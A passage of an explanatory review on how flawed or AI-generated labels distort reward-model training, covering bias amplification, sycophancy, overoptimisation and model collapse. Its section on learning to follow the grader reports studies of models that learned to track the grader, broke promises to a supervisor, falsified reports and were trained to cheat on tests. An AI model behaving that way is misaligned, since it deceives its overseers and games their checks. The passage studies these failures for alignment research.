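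They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labeler. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although it did little or did harm on some datasets. For a value concept such as manipulation, the method would favour the student's existing understanding of the concept. That would correct the labeler's mistake about warmth if the staff use "manipulation" in its ordinary sense. But if the staff had deliberately chosen a stricter meaning, and the labeler had learned it correctly, the method could train the student to override their choice.

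## What happens when a model is trained to score well under flawed labels?

The students in the last two sections learned to give labels, whereas a policy learns to write replies that score well. Suppose the chatbot company trains its chatbot on a reward built from machine labels that wrongly mark condolences as manipulative. A classifier with the same error mislabels only the condolences it receives, but the chatbot writes the replies itself, so training can stop it from writing condolences at all.

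### The exponential shift

Most training of this kind penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as, called the *reference model*. For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$. The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. The number $\beta$ is the price of moving, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

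Making a reply slightly more likely adds $r$ to the total and costs $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. At the best policy this net gain is the same for every reply, because otherwise shifting some probability from one reply to another would raise the total. So $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ doesn't vary between replies, which gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

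Now take prompts where 40% of the reference model's drafts are warm, honest and no worse than the rest. The labeler's misunderstanding costs each warm draft 1 point of reward. The formula multiplies the weight of warm drafts by $e^{-1/\beta}$, so their new share is

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{-1/\beta}}{0.4\,e^{-1/\beta} + 0.6}$$

| $\beta$ | Weight of a warm draft relative to others | Share of warm replies after training |
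|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1/2.7 | 19.7% |
| 0.5 | 1/7.4 | 8.3% |
| 0.25 | 1/55 | 1.2% |

If reward differences are log-odds, as in most reward models, a penalty of 1 for warmth means that a cool reply is labelled better than an equally good warm one about 73% of the time. A model that copied those preferences would still choose the warm reply in about 27% of such pairs, but a model trained to maximise the reward can end up almost never choosing it.

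Much smaller biases grow in the same way. In the earlier illustration of strained raters, a 3-point shift gave comforting answers 53% of preferences and a reward advantage of 0.12. If half the drafts are comforting, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises their share to 77%. (Values of $\beta$ from different systems aren't comparable, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

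The penalty on KL divergence gives little protection here. Removing every warm reply while keeping the others in the same proportions produces a divergence of only $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$ on these prompts. Drawing four drafts and keeping the one with the highest reward produces a divergence of up to 0.64. A limit loose enough to allow much useful improvement will therefore usually also allow the loss of warm replies.

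Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general version. If a share $p$ of the reference model's replies has some feature, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ among replies with the feature, $m_0$ is the average among the others, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. The change is close to zero if the reference model almost never or almost always produces the feature. Otherwise its direction depends on which group has the higher exponential average, and under strong optimisation a few extreme scores can dominate that average.

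For example, suppose 10% of drafts flatter the user. Of these, 99 in 100 score 0.2 below the other drafts, and 1 in 100 scores 3 above them. The flattering drafts score lower on average, and with $\beta = 2$ their share falls slightly, to 9.5%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 34%, mostly because of the rare high-scoring ones. Someone who checked only the average rewards would have predicted a fall in both cases.

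Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting for high reward makes a model more or less likely to agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then used *best-of-N* selection, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

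The formula describes the optimal policy, which real training only approximates. Best-of-N selection exactly follows a similar rule that replaces the exponential with a power of each reply's rank.

### How well AI feedback works

The exponential also applies to the correct part of the reward. If the labels correctly mark most manipulative replies, the training that removes condolences also removes those replies. Policies trained on AI labels have had about the same average quality as policies trained on human labels.

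*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of training on AI labels and training on human labels. Google's large language model PaLM 2 Large labelled pairs of answers that people had already labelled. The researchers trained two policies from the same small model, one on the AI labels and the other on the human labels. Human evaluators then judged the results without ties.

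| Task | AI labels that matched human labels | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | Preferred to the starting model 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | Preferred to the starting model 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of replies harmless | 76% |

The policy trained on AI labels won 50% of direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, both consistent with a tie. The AI agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73 to 77%. This comparison somewhat favours the AI, because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labellers were highly confident.

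Lee and colleagues also replaced the large labeler with one as small as the policy. Agreement on summaries dropped to 62.7%, but people still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, and the difference from the 71% with the large labeler could be chance. This would be expected if most of the extra errors were random and averaged out. However, the researchers warned that a policy could amplify biases it picks up from the labeler.

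Newer checks show that agreement varies widely. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) repeated the comparison of labels on the same three tasks with open models and found high agreement for the larger ones. The reward models that Liu and colleagues built from combined human and AI labels matched human judgment on 71.0 to 81.2% of pairs in an internal test, and the largest model scored highest. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted the human winner in only 57.3% of coding pairs, while a proprietary one did so in 73.9% of coding pairs and 87.5% of mathematics pairs. Coding and mathematics each had fewer than 200 pairs.

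Fewer studies have people judge the trained policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did so on a small scale. Non-expert annotators compared its trained policy with the starting model and gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. The majority vote of four language models gave it 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, with fewer ties. Both people and models favoured the trained policy, but the models did so by a wider margin.

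Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the least consistent annotators from a dataset flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

An average can also hide the loss that the formula predicts. A human evaluator will probably mark a cool, factual reply to a grieving user as harmless, so a policy that had stopped offering condolences altogether could still have a high harmless rate.

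### Overoptimisation

Strong optimisation can also exploit random errors. Suppose a reward model scores a thousand equally good drafts, with a small random error in each score. The highest-scoring draft is the one the reward model overrates most.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could check the true score at every stage of training. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its reference model, then fell because the policy was gaining reward from the trained reward model's mistakes.

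More labels should move that point further out, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out by how much. In their model, the possible gain in true reward is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

If the true quality of replies is normally distributed with spread $\sigma$, the best of $n$ random replies is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. A set of $M$ labelled comparisons covers at most $2M$ replies, so the labels can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. Let $p$ be the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the labels provide no more information to optimise against, and further optimisation can only exploit errors.

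The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain in gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The pattern held even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern continues, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40% (taking $p$ as 1).

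All the noise in this study was random, unlike the chatbot labeler's bias against warmth. With that bias, a million labels would let the company optimise harder before the score under the labeler's concept began to fall, but the score under the staff's concept would already have suffered.

### Good replies that carry a bias

A reward model can even give higher scores for a feature that no labeller preferred. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that tended to use the word "AI" in its better answers but not in its worse ones. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst of each four.

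Only the preferred answer contained the word "AI" in 41% of these pairs, and only the rejected answer contained it in 0.12%. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, at 36% against 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality. Given similar answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

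The researchers optimised the policy with reinforcement learning and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also tried best-of-N selection.

| Method | Answers with "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, weaker link between word and quality | 11% | 33% |

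The word didn't spread when it had no link to quality. With the original link, it became more common even when four public reward models that penalized the word selected the replies. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which the change in a feature's frequency depends on whether replies with that feature score higher, whatever the reason.

Even if the chatbot company repairs its labels so that they accurately rate overall quality, training will still make the chatbot colder if the reference model's warm drafts happen to be vaguer than its cool ones. The company would need drafts that are both warm and precise before training could separate warmth from vagueness.

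Hahm and colleagues planted their bias on purpose and leave open whether such links arise in normal training. When they trained two ordinary models with rewards learned from the biased data, the word spread much less, from 10% to 21% of answers in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. However, when biased pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise normal dataset, best-of-N selection still spread the word about as much as it did with the fully biased data.

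Existing protections reduced the bias mainly by lowering answer quality. With two reward models designed to resist this kind of exploitation, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers during reinforcement learning, but the resulting policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the word appeared in every answer, and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

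### Penalties that move the problem

A company that finds a bias in its reward can subtract it, for example with the linear correction that Fein and colleagues tested. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), however, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues show that the policy may then exploit a different feature. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with one of the Skywork reward models, subtracted points for length, and ran each setting four times.

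| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated in answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The rise is small, and some of the lost accuracy may come from the model having less room to work out an answer. But the penalty would have looked like a success if only length had been measured.

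The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a real repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the test includes each answer's true reward. Their proof uses cases with the same reward model, correction and test set but different reference models. The test scores are identical, but the correction improves one trained policy and makes another worse. This can happen because, in the exponential formula, the final policy depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as well as $r$.

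Researchers can get around this problem by optimising a policy against the corrected reward, at least briefly, and examining what the policy then writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy, using at least two different reference models. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported enough to establish a clean repair. The corrections may still have worked. When Lamparth and colleagues retested Fein and colleagues' method with best-of-N selection, results improved for four of five reward models.

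If the chatbot company cancels its penalty by adding a point for warm wording, it should also watch for flattery. Warm wording and flattery often appear in the same drafts, and the labeler already has trouble telling them apart.

### When imitation works better than optimisation

Unreliable labels may be more useful for improving example answers than as a reward. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both uses on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. A small language model wrote example answers for a larger one to imitate, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Another version of the small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers.

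After imitation alone, the larger model was more accurate than the small model it imitated. Several rounds of DPO on the unreliable comparisons then improved its accuracy little or not at all, and in some cases reduced it. To find out why, the researchers varied $\beta$ in mathematics. With perfect comparisons, a small $\beta$ worked best. With unreliable ones, a small $\beta$ led to overoptimisation, while a large $\beta$ kept the model too close to its starting point to correct the mistakes it had learned by imitation.

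Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to edit the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the new one wins, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
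5. Train a fresh model on the edited examples.

This method did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing answers without any comparisons lowered performance, so the comparisons helped even though the judge was unreliable. Starting from a fresh model each time also prevents the previous model's mistakes from carrying over through its weights.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people working under time pressure. Participants wrote 1,000 answers, with one or two minutes for each, and had up to a minute for each comment. One participant explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped woodland, and a later participant replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model steadily while DPO levelled off, as scored by GPT-4o. The study didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate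 reward model, so the finding may not apply to pipelines like Constitutional AI.

Refinement works only if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. When a warm reply and a cool one are equally good, a judge with the chatbot labeler's misunderstanding would pick the cool one about 73% of the time. If 40% of the example answers were warm and only warm answers were replaced, three rounds that each replaced 15% of the examples would remove them all.

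### Learning to follow the grader

With enough reinforcement learning, a model may go beyond preferring cool replies and learn more generally to work out what the *grader*, the automatic process that scores it, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of company leaders. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while company leaders want the task finished. A difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the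 model follows.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needs to finish its task. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
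|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The later version appears more honest than the earlier one in the last column. Only the other column shows that the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless coding-style habits across 14 sets of coding tasks and four versions of o3. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented law, although the increase was unclear on some sets. Training models to cheat on tests also increased their average shift towards the grader's preferred style, from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

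These experiments concern coding tasks and honesty, so we can only guess how far the result applies to labels such as "manipulative". If it does, the chatbot would lose the kinds of warm reply that scored badly in training. It would also predict how the labeler would judge new kinds of reply, and so extend the misunderstanding to cases the company never included.

### When the judge shares the misunderstanding

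The findings that AI feedback helps and that it does harm are compatible, because the studies mostly measured different things. Lee and colleagues' evaluators compared whole answers, while the studies of harm tracked particular features. A policy can improve on average while more of its replies become biased. In Hahm and colleagues' main experiments, the share of biased answers rose along with how often the trained model beat the starting model.

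The case for AI feedback is strongest where people judged the final policy, because using an AI judge risks the preference leakage described earlier. Suppose the chatbot's share of warm replies has fallen from 40% to 1.2%, and nothing else about its replies has changed. A judge with the same one-point penalty for warmth would prefer the new chatbot in about 59% of comparisons with the old one, so the company would record an improvement that hadn't happened.

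Some studies couldn't detect this because of their design. In an additional experiment, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used GPT-4.1 nano both to supply the preference labels for training and to judge the finished summaries. The win rate was 57.0% for standard reinforcement learning and up to 70.4% for the new method. These gains may well be real, but the test can't distinguish better summaries from summaries that only score better with GPT-4.1 nano.

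A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) checked a small Gemini model, which supplied the training reward, against a larger Gemini model that stood in for people. The two agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, and the researchers examined the 28 disagreements by hand. Any mistake the models shared would be among the 1,148 answers that nobody examined. The risk was modest in that study because both models had the correct answer to compare with, but there is no such answer for a label like "manipulative".

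Human judges can assess the chatbot independently of the labeler, but they need to see the right evidence. Someone who reads only the new chatbot's replies may find each one acceptable and never notice that condolences have disappeared. If someone at the company thought to count warm replies, they could sample responses to the same prompts before and after training. A fall from 40% to 1.2% would be obvious even in a few hundred replies.

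## What happens when the trained model labels the next round?

If a student model is more accurate than its labeler, a company may use it to label the next 100,000 replies, train a new student on those labels, and repeat the process. On a fixed set of examples, the amplification factors of successive rounds multiply, so a factor of 1.05 per round becomes 1.63 after ten rounds.

If a student gives every reply the majority label of its kind, as in the earlier calculation, nothing changes after the first round. But that student mislabels every warm, honest reply, so later students have no correct examples of that kind to learn from.

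Repeated rounds can cause two problems. Rare kinds of example can disappear from the data, which researchers call *model collapse*. The meaning of a label can also drift. For instance, "manipulative" might gradually come to cover all warm replies, regardless of how many the data contain. If the replies being labelled come from outside the loop, rare kinds keep arriving and only the labels can go wrong. If the model also writes the examples, as in Constitutional AI, both problems can occur at once.

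### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens, the reweighted die will never land on 2, and neither will any later die based on its rolls.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in models that train on earlier models' output. The models first lose information about rare cases, which the paper calls early collapse, and in late collapse their output becomes so uniform that it hardly resembles the original data.

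The simplest case assumes that each model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so the only error comes from drawing a limited number of examples. Shumailov and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, only one kind of example remains. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A kind that starts at 0.2% therefore has a 99.8% chance of ending at 0% and a 0.2% chance of ending at 100%, so its average share across many runs stays at 0.2%. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) makes a similar assumption, that the learned frequencies are right on average, and studies how limited samples cause the damage. Sampling error alone can delete a rare case, but it doesn't push a concept towards any particular misreading.

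It is also slow for all but the rarest cases. If the number of examples of a kind varies from round to round as a Poisson count (the usual model for rare events), the chance that the kind has vanished is:

| Expected examples per round at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 200 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

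The con artist's lines from the earlier example make up 200 of every 100,000 replies, so they would survive many rounds of perfect copying. Real models lose rare cases faster. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common ways of generating text, such as beam search, favour the most probable sequences. Even a perfect model using these methods would produce too much common text.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and used beam search to generate its continuation of every passage in the training set. The continuations became the next model's training data. *Perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28 when they used no original data after the first generation. When they trained for longer and mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly. Later models also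 generated some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so new errors were building up alongside the loss of rare cases.

### Keeping the original data

Much of the early alarm about model collapse came from experiments that discarded the old data each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it.

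Their mathematical model is a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to numbers that the previous one generated with some random noise. The error after $n$ rounds is roughly proportional to a sum that depends on what each round trains on:

| Training data in each round | Sum | $n$ = 10 | $n$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$ | 10 | 100 |
| Only the newest model's output, in batches that keep growing | $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ | 2.9 | 5.2 |
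| The original data and every batch since | $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. At round $i$, the newest batch makes up $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fitted values by $1/i$ as much as it would alone, which adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The middle row shows that more data isn't enough if all of it comes from the latest model.

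Experiments with small language models followed this pattern. Researchers trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each model write a dataset of the same size to train the next. Test error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old stories were kept and the new ones added. When each replacement set was larger than the last, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

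Image generators did less well. When they trained only on their predecessors' pictures of faces, they eventually produced a single face. When they trained on accumulated data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared and the error kept rising slowly. For a value concept, the lost details could be the unusual cases that mark its boundary.

In the master's thesis *Context Collapse* (2025), Ott proved that two simple kinds of model collapse with probability 1, not just on average, unless the data are kept or grow fast enough. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), keeping all the data can fill the training set with so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. Training on the original data plus only the latest synthetic batch also prevents collapse if the synthetic share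 is small.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report findings that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models can make it worse. These findings conflict with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues partly because researchers define "collapse" differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit. Other researchers use the term for any model that does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of real data, even if its error stops growing.

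Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use the second definition and extend the theory to many models that train on one another's output. They draw an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Real data sources and models that never retrain count as stable. A retraining model collapses if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models, and the models that learn from it then collapse too. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it trains on a stable source, because it also trains on a model that has only ever learned from its own output.

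Under this rule, the chatbot company could protect against collapse by freezing its first labeler and using some of that labeler's labels in every round. But the theory assumes that the stable models learned from data that represent the target correctly. A frozen labeler that confuses warmth with manipulation would add the same mistake to every batch.

The sums in the table also hold only if the errors are random. Suppose each round instead shifts the answers by a fixed amount $\delta$ in the same direction. The newest batch then moves the accumulated average by $\delta/i$, and the shifts add up to $\delta(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots)$, which grows slowly but without limit. Accumulation therefore only slows systematic error, although it keeps random error under control. To stop the drift, the company needs new human labels as well as the old ones.

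### How a small bias adds up

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how many new human labels are enough to limit the growth of bias. In one example, two thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which. The most accurate classifier labels every photograph "nurse". If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of photographs labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that labels a random two thirds of the photographs "nurse" is less accurate, but keeps the share at 67%.

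A training method is *faithful* if the model's labels have nearly the same bias as the labels it trained on. To measure this, a developer chooses a statistic, such as the share of replies labelled "manipulative", and compares its value in the model's labels with its value in the training labels. The faithfulness error $\delta$ is the largest average difference across all possible labellings of the training examples.

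Suppose each round trains on $m$ new human labels and $k$ labels from the latest model, and discards older data. Let $b_t$ be the model's bias after round $t$, compared with the human labels. Only the machine labels carry the previous bias, and they make up a share $r = k/(m+k)$ of the data. Training then adds at most $\delta$:

$$b_t \le \delta + r\,b_{t-1}$$

Applying this again and again gives a geometric sum:

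$$b_t \le \delta\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-r} = \delta\,\frac{m+k}{m}$$

Taori and Hashimoto proved the same limit for data that accumulate. Let $a_t$ be the bias of the whole dataset and $n_t$ its size, and suppose that $a_{t-1}$ is at most $\delta k/m$. The old labels have bias $a_{t-1}$, the new human labels have none, and the new machine labels have at most $a_{t-1} + \delta$. The average is

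$$a_t \le \frac{(n_t - m)\,a_{t-1} + k\delta}{n_t} \le \frac{(n_t - m)\,\delta k/m + k\delta}{n_t} = \frac{\delta k}{m}$$

so the dataset stays within its limit from one round to the next. The model trained on it adds at most one more $\delta$, which gives $\delta(m+k)/m$ again.

If $\delta$ is half a percentage point and each round has 100,000 new labels, the limit is $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ points when 1,000 of them come from people and 5 points when 10,000 do. The next table starts from a small human seed and shows how fast the bias could approach these limits if every round added the full half point in the same direction.

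| Human labels per 100,000 | Limit (points) | Old data discarded: 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Old data kept: 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.2 | 32 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Over the first ten rounds, keeping the old data makes a bigger difference than going from no human labels to 10,000. Human labels matter more in a long loop, especially one that discards old data.

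These figures are upper limits, and the real drift can be far smaller. The faithfulness error usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and errors from different rounds can partly cancel. But the theorem assumes that the examples keep coming from the same source, and it measures bias relative to the human labels. If the staff who label replies in every round share a distaste for warmth, the loop can stay within its limit and still reproduce that distaste.

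Correcting random errors also conflicts with faithfulness. The student that follows the majority raises the error rate on warm, honest replies from 75% to 100%, so its faithfulness error within that group is at least 25 points. Even with 10,000 human labels in every round, the formula gives a limit of 250 points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. The first used computer-generated images, half of which showed dogs. Each round added 5,000 images to an initial 50,000. After about 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when a model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

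The second task used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, a faithfulness error of about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time with 80% machine labels and 95% of the time with 50%. For activities with more men, the predictions shifted towards men in the same way. A large gap between the training labels and the first model's own labels was an early warning that predictions would shift further over repeated rounds. The chatbot company could check for such a gap without any new human labels, but only if it thought to count warm replies separately.

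In the third task, a small language model completed sentences from the web. When the researchers sampled from the model's probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose slightly over the rounds, from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeds the theoretical limit, which doesn't apply here because beam search isn't faithful. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data cut the final number to 0.8, but it also made the text less coherent and more likely to be copied from the training set.

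### Models that score their own answers

The experiments so far tracked classes of images or features of text. Preference labels are closer to value concepts. Yuan and colleagues introduced *self-rewarding* training in 2024. In this method, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, ranks them, and trains with DPO on pairs of its best and worst answers. The trained model then writes and ranks the answers for the next round.

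*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 of about 7 billion parameters, each first trained on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. Models of this size are poor judges when asked to write a score, so the researchers scored each answer by how much more likely the current model was to write it than the original model was. Any answer that the last round of training made more likely, rightly or wrongly, therefore scores higher in the next round.

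CREAM is designed to keep mistakes from building up. It has the previous round's model rank the same answers and calculates $C$, the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Training then gives weight $C$ to the current model's ordering and $1-C$ to the reverse, which is equivalent to changing the label from 1 to $C$. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics after two rounds of preference training.

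| Model | Before | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |

The external reward model had the advantage of using the correct answers to the tests' training questions. It made far more difference to the weaker Llama 2 than CREAM did. Over three more rounds with Llama 3, plain self-rewarding fell to 68.6%, while CREAM peaked at 83.7% and then slipped to 82.7%.

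But agreement between successive models is weak evidence that either is right. By the second round, CREAM's models put 92% of pairs in the same order, but in separate tests they ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly. If both figures held for the same pairs, the models would agree on the wrong order for at least about 22% of them. CREAM also averages $C$ over all prompts, so it softens every label by the same amount and can't single out the doubtful ones. If two successive labelers shared the misunderstanding about warmth, the method would treat it as reliable.

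The five tests have correct answers, so the fall to 40.1% is a loss of ability. It shows that errors in a model's own preference labels can build up, but not how the meaning of a value concept would change.

### When a preference grows and a gap shrinks

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured drift in a preference more directly. In their main task, a language model continued news articles, and a classifier marked each continuation as left-leaning or right-leaning. On a balanced test set, a neutral model should score about 0.5. To simulate users leaving a model that serves them badly, the researchers also lowered one group's share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds.

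That change in the prompts alone could shift the model, so the researchers ran a comparison with the same changing mix of prompts but replaced the model's text with real articles. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's right-leaning share, which started at 0.559.

| Training in each round | Real text, after 3 rounds | Model's own text, after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last model | 0.598 | 0.714 |
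| Start again from the base model | 0.609 | 0.649 |

Most of the rise to 0.714 therefore came from training on the model's own text. Restarting from the base model each time limited the rise, presumably because mistakes no longer carried over through the weights. Text quality also fell, from 2.54 to 2.25 on a scale where 3 is clean and 0 is noise.

Accumulating old data slowed the growth of this bias but didn't stop it. In a second task, which measured a preference for factual over creative writing, accumulation kept the model close to its level with real data. This suggests that the benefit depends on the task, as it did in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

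In a third task, the groups were easy and hard mathematics problems. The accuracy gap between them tended to shrink over the rounds, but overall accuracy fell. A company that tracked only the gap would have mistaken the model's decline for progress towards equal treatment. The same could happen with a value concept if a labeler became equally unreliable on warm and cool replies.

In smaller experiments on the news task, the bias still grew from 0.62 to 0.72 when half of the text in each round came from a second model. When only a fifth of the text came from the model itself, the bias rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in the first round and then fell to 0.67. In a preliminary run with DPO, the bias fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, while quality improved.

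That last result seems to conflict with the decline under self-rewarding training, which also uses DPO. One difference is that a separate detector of garbled text chose the preferred answers on the news task, while the self-rewarding models judged their own answers. An outside judge can stop a loop from reinforcing its own scores. But a single run of three rounds is weak evidence, and the detector may have had no political bias to pass on, since it only detects garbled text.

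### When people choose what the model learns from

People can stay involved by selecting from the model's outputs instead of writing new labels. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model repeatedly retrained on the outputs people select moves towards producing what those people prefer. Selection is then a form of preference optimisation, even though nobody trains a reward model.

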